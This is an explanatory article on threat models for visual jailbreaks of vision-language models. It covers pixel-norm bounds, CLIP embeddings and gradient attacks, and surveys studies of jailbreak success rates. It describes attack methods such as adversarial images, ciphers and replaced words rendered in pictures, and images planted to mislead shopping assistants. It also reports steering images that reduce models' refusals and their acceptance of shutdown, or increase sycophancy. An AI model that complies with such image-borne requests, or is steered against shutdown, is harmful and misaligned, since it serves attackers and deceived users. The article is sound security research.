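# Pixel-norm and embedding-space threat models for visual jailbreaks of multimodal models

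## What is an l_p bound on an image, and what is a visual jailbreak?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Companies that deploy VLMs train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence. A visual jailbreak is an image that, together with some text prompt, makes a VLM produce output that this training was meant to prevent.

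Anyone who claims that a model withstands visual jailbreaks has to say which images the claim covers, since nobody can test every image. Most research follows older work on image classifiers and covers every image whose pixels differ from those of an ordinary image, called the reference image, by at most a small fixed amount. This set is called an l_p ball. A newer proposal instead limits the distance between the vectors that an image encoder such as CLIP computes, without limiting how much the pixels change. Both approaches depend on how a vision-language model (VLM) processes an image.

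### From pixels to text

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set out the route that such a grid takes through LLaVA, an early open VLM whose layout many later models share. Software first crops the picture to a square and resizes it. A vision encoder φ then divides the square into patches, 576 of them in the version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined, and computes a vector for each patch. These vectors have the wrong length for the language model, so a projector (in the original LLaVA a single matrix W) converts each one to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors in one sequence with the text prompt t, and generates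 its answer a one token, or word fragment, at a time:

$$p(a \mid x, t) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid W\varphi(x),\, t,\, a_{<i})$$

Newer models keep this layout but change its parts. A small multi-layer network has replaced LLaVA's matrix, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this form. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) cuts a large image into tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image, while *Youtu-VL* (2026) accepts images at their native resolution. Most developers now train the encoder and language model together, but *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) returns to training only the projector. Its 50-million-parameter projector connects a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model without built-in vision. The converted patches enter the language model "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

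This route is important to an attacker because it is smooth. A small change to a pixel changes the patch vectors only slightly, so the attacker can calculate which changes raise the probability of any chosen answer fastest. A text prompt, by contrast, can only change by whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) called the visual input a weak link for this reason in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. The text-token attack they ran for comparison took roughly 12 times as much computation as their pixel attack.

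### CLIP and cosine similarity

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. CLIP compares two embeddings u and v by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

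$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine also determines the straight-line distance between two embeddings, because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$ for vectors of that length. For instance, a cosine of 0.9 means a distance of about 0.45.

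CLIP's training is contrastive. A batch of N images and their N captions gives N² possible pairings, of which N are real. The loss rewards high cosine similarity for the real pairs and low similarity for the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 real pairs with more than a billion false ones. The loss does not include pixel distance. Two photographs of a beach that would suit the same captions tend to have similar embeddings even if very few of their pixels match, which is why CLIP appeals to anyone who wants to bound what a picture shows.

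CLIP's loss acts on a single vector per image, but LLaVA's language model receives the grid of patch vectors from inside the encoder. Closeness between two images' single vectors therefore does not guarantee that their patch vectors are close.

The patch vectors already carry much of the picture's content. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the projector's output could separate object patches from background patches with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and that all 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. But the average image vector entered the language model almost at right angles to the average text vector, with a cosine of 0.02, and the cosine only reached 0.91 by layer 77. A picture can therefore probably supply inputs that no sequence of words would produce.

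### How a jailbreak differs from a mistake

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as getting past a model's safety mechanisms so that it generates unsafe or unintended output. A visual jailbreak does this with an image, so it differs from the failures that most research on manipulated images has studied.

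If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", it has made an error because the photograph has a correct label. A VLM asked to describe the photograph has no single correct answer, but the picture still determines whether its description is true, so it would be wrong to say that a dog is lying on the sofa. If someone submits the same photograph with a request for dangerous instructions and the VLM complies, that is also a failure, but not because of any fact about the cat. The VLM might describe the cat perfectly in the same reply.

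The difference shows in the mathematics. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write an attack on correctness as a search for the change δ to the input x that pushes the model's output F(x + δ) furthest from a true output $y_{\text{true}}$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}\big)$$

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For a jailbreak they write instead

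$$\max_{\delta}\; P\big(\text{harmful content appears in } F(x+\delta)\big)$$

and $y_{\text{true}}$ has gone. Their survey accordingly keeps attacks on integrity apart from attacks on safety; of the 65 works whose experiments it tabulates, 20 fall under the first heading and 21 under the second.

With no correct label to compare the output against, a judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as having produced the forbidden output, so its accuracy depends on that judge. Qi and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each instruction in their main illustration and read them by hand. Later work mostly uses another language model as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, so success rates from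 different judges may not measure the same thing.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. They add that if a defence's threat model covers only changes of l_2 size up to 1.5, researchers may learn something useful from an attack that uses another kind of change, but that attack does not break the defence.

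An attacker's goal might be any error, one particular error, or a jailbreak. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where they can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

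The perturbation set is the set of inputs the attacker is allowed to use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) separate two questions: whether the attacker chooses the starting image or is given one, and how much the attacker may then change it. The cases they consider range from changes no human could detect to any input at all.

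Qi and colleagues' paper shows why a threat model should state which images the attacker may use. They sought a single image that would make a model obey many different harmful instructions, and their main experiments assumed white-box access. They ran two versions of the attack with the same goal and the same attacker knowledge. In one, every pixel value had to stay within 16/255 of its value in a photograph of a panda; in the other, the attacker could use any image. They reported jailbreaks of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, all VLMs from 2023. Stopping every attack in the first version would not show whether a defense works against the second.

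### The l_∞ and l_2 balls

Scale the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1, and write the image as a list x of n numbers. An additive perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, and the attacker submits x + δ. Two ways of measuring the size of δ dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which adds up changes over the whole picture. Both belong to a family with a parameter p, hence "l_p". The l_p ball with budget ε around x is the set of all valid images x + δ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, and an attacker confined to it who wants to fool a classifier f on an image with label y has to solve

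$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Jain and colleagues attach the same constraint to the jailbreak objective above.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for older encoders, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The classic budget of ε = 8/255 in l_∞ lets each value move by 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, about 3% of its range. If every value moves by the full amount, the l_2 size of the change is

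$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 388 \times 0.0314 \approx 12.2$$

No image in the l_∞ ball is further than that from x in l_2 distance. This limit is about 3% of the l_2 distance between an all-black and an all-white image, which is 388.

The converse does not hold. An l_2 budget of 12.2 also lets the attacker turn one 7 × 7 pixel square from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which the l_∞ ball forbids because it limits the change to every pixel value. An l_2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size, since the same 8/255 limit allows an l_2 change of about 18.3 at 336 × 336 pixels.

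The l_∞ ball contains an enormous number of images, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible images. If no value is near 0 or 255, each can take 17 whole-number settings, which gives about 10^185,217 different images. Qi and colleagues put the number of all possible images of this size at about 10^362,507.

### Searching the ball

Random sampling is very unlikely to find the worst image in such a set. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, which a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Attackers therefore use the gradient. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference method for image classifiers.

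PGD starts at the reference image or at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and moves each value a small step in the direction that raises it. If the new image lies outside the ball, the projection step moves it back in. In an l_∞ ball, projection clips each value to its allowed range. With a budget of 8, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so a value of 110 is reset to 108. In an l_2 ball, projection shrinks the whole of δ until it fits. PGD then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Because the loss surface has many peaks, careful evaluators run the search from several starting points.

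A successful search proves that the ball contains a bad image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it contains none. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. They could not exclude an isolated peak that the search had missed. Searching can also take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need an iteration limit in the thousands to estimate robustness accurately.

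### Why classifier research chose these balls

By 2021, an overwhelming majority of additive perturbations in the computer-vision literature were norm-bounded, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021). This is partly because norm bounds are convenient. One line of mathematics defines the ball, and the projection in PGD takes very little compute. Two groups that use the same dataset, norm and ε can also compare results directly. For example, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and invited others to lower that figure.

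The balls also make proofs easier. A certificate is a proof that some property holds for every input in a perturbation set. Suppose a classifier scores the correct label higher than any other by a margin m, and this margin can shrink by at most K for each unit of l_2 change in the pixels. Then we know, without running an attack, that the classifier gives the same answer for every image less than m/K from the original in l_2 distance. This kind of argument needs a set with a simple shape, unlike the set of all pictures that a person would still call a cat.

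The most fundamental reason for using an l_p ball is to avoid having people label every attack image, which is slow and expensive. Scoring a classifier on a manipulated image requires knowing the right answer for that image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents the ball as a way to get that answer by copying the clean image's label to everything near it. On this account, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, and Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim was to keep changes imperceptible.

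He also used the label argument to favor l_∞ over l_2, with an example from handwritten digits. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per value to a "4" leaves it a "4" but moves it 4.8 in l_2, which is further than the 2.83 between some "4" and some "9" in the dataset. In l_∞ the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest digit of another class is 0.76 away, so a ball can include the noisy copy without including a different digit.

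None of these researchers thought the l_p ball described real attackers. Goodfellow called it a toy game, and Carlini and colleagues called the threat model "highly limited". They defended it as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, but passing the test does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the ball.

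All of this assumes that every image in the ball has the same correct label as the reference image. If so, any change of answer inside the ball is an error, and the largest ε for which the assumption holds is a principled perturbation budget. The assumption is reasonable for an image of a cat with ε = 8/255.

A visual jailbreak has no label to preserve. Rando and colleagues point out that the safety property does not depend on the input, since harmful output should never occur. The model should refuse whether it is given the reference image, another image in the ball or an image outside it. The reasoning used to choose ε in classifier research therefore gives no value for jailbreaks, and a small budget needs some other justification, such as an attacker who has to keep a person from noticing the change.

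## Does the attacker need to keep the image change small?

Whether an attacker has to hide a change to an image depends on who supplies the image and who else will look at it.

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who wants instructions that a VLM should refuse. They choose the image, type the request and read the answer themselves. Nobody else has to see the image, so the change doesn't need to be small. The image can be an altered photograph, coloured static or a page of writing.

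In other cases the attacker is a third party who plants an image for someone else's assistant to read. A seller could alter a product photo that shoppers will ask their assistants about. The shopper may look at the photo too, and coloured static would give the attack away. The seller may not need the assistant to produce forbidden text, since a false description of the product would be enough. A shopper might distrust a claim in the listing but believe the same claim from their own assistant. This is called authority laundering, because the attacker's claim gains credibility by coming from the assistant.

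A small l_p bound is a stealth requirement. It makes sense for the seller, who starts from a real photo and wants it to look untouched, but makes little sense for the user, who has no picture that the submission must resemble. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the user chooses the starting image and may change all of it. Qi and colleagues wrote of their own attack that a jailbreak image does not have to be imperceptible, and that the small bounds most defences assume therefore no longer apply.

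The requirement to keep the change small is an imperfect fit even for the seller. A shopper rarely has the original photo to compare with the altered one, so a new photo would work just as well if it looked ordinary. Staying close to a reference image is one way to make a photo look ordinary, but semantic edits can also achieve this while changing far more pixels.

### A visible patch

Some third parties control only part of what the camera sees. Someone can put a sticker on a road sign or a poster on a shop wall, but cannot touch the rest of the picture. If M is the set of pixel values that the sticker covers, the perturbation set is

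$$\{x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \notin M\}$$

The attacker can set the pixels inside M to any values but can't change the rest of the image. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image. If it turns every pixel it covers from black to white, the change has an l_∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an l_2 size of √7,500 ≈ 87. The largest l_2 change within the 8/255 ball was 12.2.

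People can see the sticker, but the attacker only needs them to take it for a normal one. The natural limit is therefore on the patch's area and position. A small l_∞ ball excludes nearly all such patches, even though this attacker is a third party who needs stealth.

### Hiding from a filter

A company that runs a VLM can screen images automatically before the model reads them. The user then has to get past the screen, which is an objection to the claim that the user has nobody to hide from.

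Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed such a screen in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*. It splits an image into two regions and computes the entropy of each, a measure of how widely the pixel values spread. Attacks that add text or an artificial panel to one part of a picture tend to make the two entropies differ, so the screen flags images where the difference is large. They built it mainly for two known attacks of this kind and acknowledged that many other techniques can get around it.

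The screen cannot measure l_p distance because it receives only the submitted image, with no reference image to subtract. It might rate an unaltered photograph with a busy lower half and a plain sky as more suspicious than a photograph with faint noise all over.

Kao and colleagues also argue that stealth and success pull against each other. Let X be the harmful response that the attacker wants, drawn from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the text and image that the attacker submits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often the model can produce X. The probability $P_e$ that it produces something else satisfies

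$$P_e \;\ge\; \frac{H(X) - I(X; Y_1, Y_2) - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{X}|}$$

Here H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which response the attacker wants, and I is the number of bits of information about it that the text and image carry together. With 16 equally likely responses, H(X) is 4. If the text and image carry only 1 bit about the choice, the attack must fail at least (4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 50% of the time. If they carry 3 bits, the bound is zero and places no limit on the attack's success rate.

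The inequality is sound, but it concerns how much of the request reaches the model, not how stealthy the attack is. To connect the two, Kao and colleagues claim that an attacker who closes the entropy gaps also minimises the information. This seems doubtful, because an image with the same request written in both halves has no entropy gap and still carries the whole request. Stealthier attacks may well succeed less often against particular filters, but this argument doesn't establish that they must, and it gives no value for ε.

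### What small changes can do

Qi and colleagues also measured how much harm their 2023 attack caused at each pixel budget. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each instruction from MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage they counted as successful attacks.

| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
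|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Within 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Within 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Within 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| No bound | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The simple average across the four columns rises from 36% with the ordinary photo to 63% at 16/255 and 79% with no bound, so the smallest budget produced about three fifths of the full increase. Qi and colleagues optimised the images on a small set of hateful sentences, but disinformation and advice on violence also rose, which is why they called the effect a jailbreak.

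In two columns, the 32/255 image did better than the unbounded one. An unbounded search can also choose any image within the 32/255 limit, so its strongest possible attack must be at least as strong. Either the search failed to find that attack or chance affected the figures, since 40 instructions is a small sample. The search also maximised the probability of the hateful sentences rather than the success rate in the table. An automated test on 1,225 prompts that invite toxic text showed a similar levelling off. The share of toxic outputs was 34.8% with the ordinary photo, 53.6% at 16/255, 67.2% at 64/255 and 66.0% with no bound.

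MiniGPT-4 was weak by later standards and complied with about half of the requests for violent or criminal content even with the ordinary photo. But the attack also worked on a version of LLaVA whose language model had more safety training, raising toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Much smaller budgets are enough to change what a newer model reports seeing. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026), Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tried to make Qwen3-VL describe one picture as if it were another. They altered the pixels of a source picture, say of a dog, until the vectors entering the language model resembled those of a target picture, say of a cat, at each position. A wrong description is not a jailbreak, but it is what a third party would need to mislead someone.

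The attack counted as successful only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the source was present, each in a separate conversation. It succeeded on 8.7% of 469 image pairs at ε = 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. On 128 video pairs, it succeeded on 35.9% at 1/255.

Many attacks that failed the full test still misled the model. At 4/255, the model confirmed the target's presence in 80.6% of the image pairs, about twice as many as passed the full test. It often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. In one successful case, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the stone steps from the dog's photograph.

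Zhang and colleagues also ran an older attack, which optimises the image for one chosen answer. Its strict success rate stayed around 24% as the allowed pixel change rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while their own method kept improving. An evaluator using only the older attack would have overestimated the model's robustness throughout that range.

The result has limits that matter especially to a third party. Zhang and colleagues had the model's weights and optimised each image against that exact model. They did not test whether the images work on other models or survive compression and resizing. A seller who uploads a photo to a shopping site usually can't stop the site from compressing it, and may not know which assistant the shopper uses. A user who attacks a model directly can often send the exact file, but doesn't need to keep the change small. Qi and colleagues found that adding noise to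 their jailbreak images and then having a generative model redraw them neutralised the attack. They did not test this defence against an attacker who plans for it.

The experiment itself also has gaps. The method worked about as well on the older Qwen2.5-VL (33.0% at 4/255) but did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 in the time allowed. A single language model judged all the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. The 38.2% is therefore evidence that open-weight models can fail at 4/255 when the altered pixels reach them intact, not an estimate of how often a planted picture would succeed.

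### Images that steer a model

Another line of work has no reference image to preserve, which affects its choice of budget. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes vectors called activations. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to these activations can make the model more or less likely to refuse. Researchers usually find the steering vector by comparing the activations for contrasting answers, such as a refusal and a compliant reply. Adding it normally requires access to the model's internals whenever the model runs.

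In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) replaced the steering vector with an image. They searched for an image that makes the model's activations match those the steering vector would have produced, across many prompts. The search requires the model's weights, but afterwards anyone who can submit an image can use the result. They tested refusal, willingness to accept being shut down, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong).

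In *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) then optimised one image for two models at once. The next table shows how far each method lowered the three behaviours. For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. The score is the average share, out of 100, that went to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour and model | Neutral image | Steering vector | Image for one model | Image for both models |
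|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 33.4 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Accepting shutdown, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Accepting shutdown, Idefics2 | 45.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 62.3 |
| Sycophancy, Idefics2 | 75.5 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 58.1 |

Images optimised for one model did about as well as steering vectors, and sometimes better. They could raise some scores as well as lower them. One raised Idefics2's refusal score to 94.0, although none raised sycophancy by even a point. Written instructions to be more helpful did not lower the refusal score on either model. The images lowered scores on a general knowledge test of about 14,000 questions by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an operator who monitored only ordinary performance would probably miss them.

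The researchers measured which of two prepared answers the model favoured. They did not have a judge read freely written replies to harmful requests, so a lower refusal score does not show that a jailbreak would succeed. The sycophancy test also had only 50 questions.

Balakrishnan and Phute set the pixel budget to 255/255 for the single-model images in *VISOR++* because their uses did not require a particular input image. At that budget the l_∞ ball contains every possible image, so there is no bound. The first paper treats a constraint on the image as optional and gives no ε. Its scores are identical to those for the single-model images in *VISOR++*, which suggests that its images were unbounded too. These experiments show what a user could do with a free choice of image, but not whether a third party could hide the same effect in a photograph.

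### Does removing the bound make attacks easy?

Jailbreaking is mostly easy for someone who has the model's weights and can submit any image, but judging by Qi and colleagues' figures, it was already fairly easy at 16/255. It is harder for a user of a commercial model, who normally doesn't have the weights. They have to optimise an image on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model they want to attack.

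In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images against 30 models one at a time and against three groups of eight. Another language model scored the replies, which had to be both harmful and practically useful to count. Every image jailbroke the models it was optimised on, and attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

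They then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four models that began from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. They came close to the maximum score only when they attacked eight near-copies of a target, and this attack also failed when the target's training had an extra first stage that fitted only the projector. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes image vectors to its language model.

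Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that image attacks often fail to transfer to other models partly because the attacker has so many images to choose from. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels, which allows roughly 10^2,000,000 possible images if each color value can take all 256 settings. A well-known text attack that does transfer has at most about 10^100 possibilities. They conjecture that a search over so many images can find one that works only because of quirks in the attacked models. They do not claim that transferable image attacks don't exist, only that serious efforts mostly failed to find them.

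*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with an attack called UltraBreak, which optimises a single image using only one open model and does not start from a natural photograph. On five other open models, the average attack success rate was 71% for one set of harmful requests and 52% for another. On three small commercial models, it was 32%.

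Those figures need to be compared with the rates for the same models with no attack, which were 41%, 6% and 20%. One of the open models, a version of LLaVA, complied with 80% of the first set even without an attack. The wording that accompanies the image also contributed. In a separate comparison on four of the open models, the wording alone reached 25% on the second set, and adding the image raised the rate to 58%. So the image seems to transfer between open models, but the gain on commercial ones was only about 12 percentage points, and that test left out the most harmful requests.

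The UltraBreak results are consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture. When Cui and colleagues removed their method's search restrictions, the attacked model's success rate on the first set of requests rose from 82% to 90%, but the average on the four other models fell from 72% to 52%, so the restrictions had helped the attack transfer. These restrictions favour smooth patterns that keep working when the image moves or rotates. They do not limit the image's distance from a reference image, so an attacker can benefit from restricting the search while still using images far outside any small l_p ball.

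The user's main obstacle is access to the model, and a limit on pixel changes neither describes that obstacle nor adds to it. The l_p ball better describes an attacker who makes a covert, additive change to an image that someone else will use. This attacker must work with an existing picture and keep the change unnoticed, and can deliver the altered pixels nearly intact. A defender worried about this attacker has good reason to test budgets of 4/255 and below, and to consider encoders trained against covert changes. The defender would learn very little from those tests about a user who uploads their own picture.

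## Which image jailbreaks fall outside a small l_p ball?

Almost any edit that a person would notice takes an image out of a small l_p ball, whether or not it changes what the picture shows. On a 224 × 224 image, the ε = 8/255 ball allows changes of at most 0.031 per value and 12.2 in l_2 distance. Suppose someone brightens a photograph by adding 0.1 to each of its 150,528 values, none of which was above 0.9. The change has an l_∞ size of 0.1 and an l_2 size of

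$$0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$$

If they instead turn a black 50 × 50 pixel square white, the change has an l_∞ size of 1 and an l_2 size of about 86.6, the same as for the sticker above.

The brightened photograph and the one with the square are both well outside the ball. Brightening doesn't change what the photograph shows, but the square might. It could be a blank patch on a dark wall, or it could cover the only object that matters.

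An edit with a smaller l_2 distance can also change the meaning more. Replacing a word that fits in a 30 × 10 pixel box on a photographed page alters at most 900 values, so the l_2 distance is at most 30. That is less than the distance for the brightening, but the new word may reverse the meaning of the sentence.

Attackers who aren't limited to a small l_p ball can change an image's colours, textures or style, swap an object in the scene, or alter text in the image. They can also create an entire image to convey a request. Colour and style seem to matter least for jailbreaks, although they can influence a model in other ways.

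### Colour, texture and style

Researchers were already attacking image classifiers with images outside a small l_p ball in the 2010s. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that a small-norm change is sufficient but not necessary for an altered image to fool a person. Its method used a generative model that separates aspects of a picture, so the attacker could choose which ones to change and still get a realistic image.

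A recent test on VLMs suggests that colour has little effect on jailbreak success. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on white 1024 × 1024-pixel pages. They sent the pages to four VLMs, first unaltered and then with various visual changes, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives some of the attack success rates in percent.

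| Change to the page | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Inverted colours | 5.4 | 17.4 | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Grey background | 8.1 | 17.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |
| Lower contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Inverting an image's colours moves it further in pixel distance than rotating it does, but has less effect on jailbreak success. Inverting a black-and-white page changes nearly every value by 1. The resulting l_2 distance is close to 1,774, the largest possible at this size, but inversion changed every success rate by less than a percentage point. Rotation only changes pixels that had ink before or have ink afterwards. If ink covers a tenth of the page, rotation changes at most a fifth of the values, so the distance can't exceed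 about 793. Yet rotation roughly halved the success rate on three of the four models.

Differences of a few points in the table may be noise, because unaltered pages with the same font size scored 48.2% on Qwen3-VL in another part of the study, rather than 43.4%.

An image's style can steer a model without jailbreaking it. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) studies an agent that chooses one of four images, as a shopping assistant might choose between products. The attacker controls one image and wants the agent to pick it. Kang and colleagues moved that image's CLIP embedding towards a flattering description, such as "premium quality", and had the image generator Stable Diffusion redraw the image to match. The method penalises visible departures from the original but sets no limit on pixel changes. The agent only chooses an image, so it produces nothing that its safety training forbids.

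Kang and colleagues tested this attack on 100 pictures and three open models: LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B. Each test began with a deliberately unappealing version of the picture. They reported a 100% success rate on all three models, compared with 22% to 36% for the better of two pixel-based attacks and 18% to 24% for redrawing the picture without optimising its embedding.

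An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the attacker's image in more than a quarter of 100 trials with the order shuffled, so the 100% success rate does not mean that the agents always chose that image. An agent that chose at random would pass this test about 45% of the time. Kang and colleagues say that success stayed high when they raised the threshold, so the effect is probably real, but the 100% figure gives little information about its size. They also queried the target model during the search to see whether each new image was winning, which a seller might not be able to do with a shopper's assistant.

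### Replaced objects, replaced words and composed pictures

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested pictures that supply the harmful part of a request. They started from 159 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The text prompts no longer stated the harmful request openly, and the model had to recover it from one of four kinds of image:

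- a realistic scene in which a harmless object has replaced a dangerous one;
- a book cover, poster or sign on which a placeholder has replaced a revealing word;
- a cipher, which writes the request in invented symbols and comes with a picture of the key;
- a set of visual riddles whose answers are the missing words.

None of these attacks requires access to the model's weights or gradients. Each has a text-only counterpart, such as a cipher of nonsense words with a written key. The next table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of up to five attempts succeeded, with the rate for the text counterpart in brackets. The images with replaced objects and the images with replaced words share one text counterpart.

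| Model | Replaced object | Replaced word | Cipher | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 (8.1) | 12.9 (8.1) | 40.9 (10.7) | 13.8 (39.6) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 (16.9) | 14.4 (16.9) | 8.2 (5.7) | 13.2 (24.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 (58.8) | 32.8 (58.8) | 97.5 (89.3) | 52.2 (67.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6 (19.0) | 48.6 (19.0) | 14.5 (15.1) | 6.3 (no figure) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 35.6 (29.5) | 51.5 (29.5) | 86.2 (86.8) | 29.6 (51.6) |
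| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.1 (39.0) | 58.1 (39.0) | 87.4 (84.9) | 38.4 (62.3) |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful requests in images. Their clearest example is the cipher, which succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40.9% of requests as an image and 10.7% as text. The image version also did better against GPT-5.2, but only by 13 successful requests to 9.

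The image did better in 11 of the table's 23 comparisons, though, and the text did better in 12, including every comparison between riddles. The table therefore doesn't show that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text. On Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models, the cipher succeeded on more than 84% of requests in either form. The main weakness of those models seems to be that they comply with disguised requests, and it makes little difference whether the disguise is an image or text.

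FigStep, an older method that renders a request as text in a picture, reached 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any of the four new kinds of image. On GPT-5.2 it reached only 3.8%.

Three language models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), two of which were also targets, classified each reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority label was used, and ties went to the label furthest from compliance. Only full compliance counted as a success, which is stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal. However, the appendix on replaced words also counts partial compliance, so it is unclear whether its figures follow the same rule.

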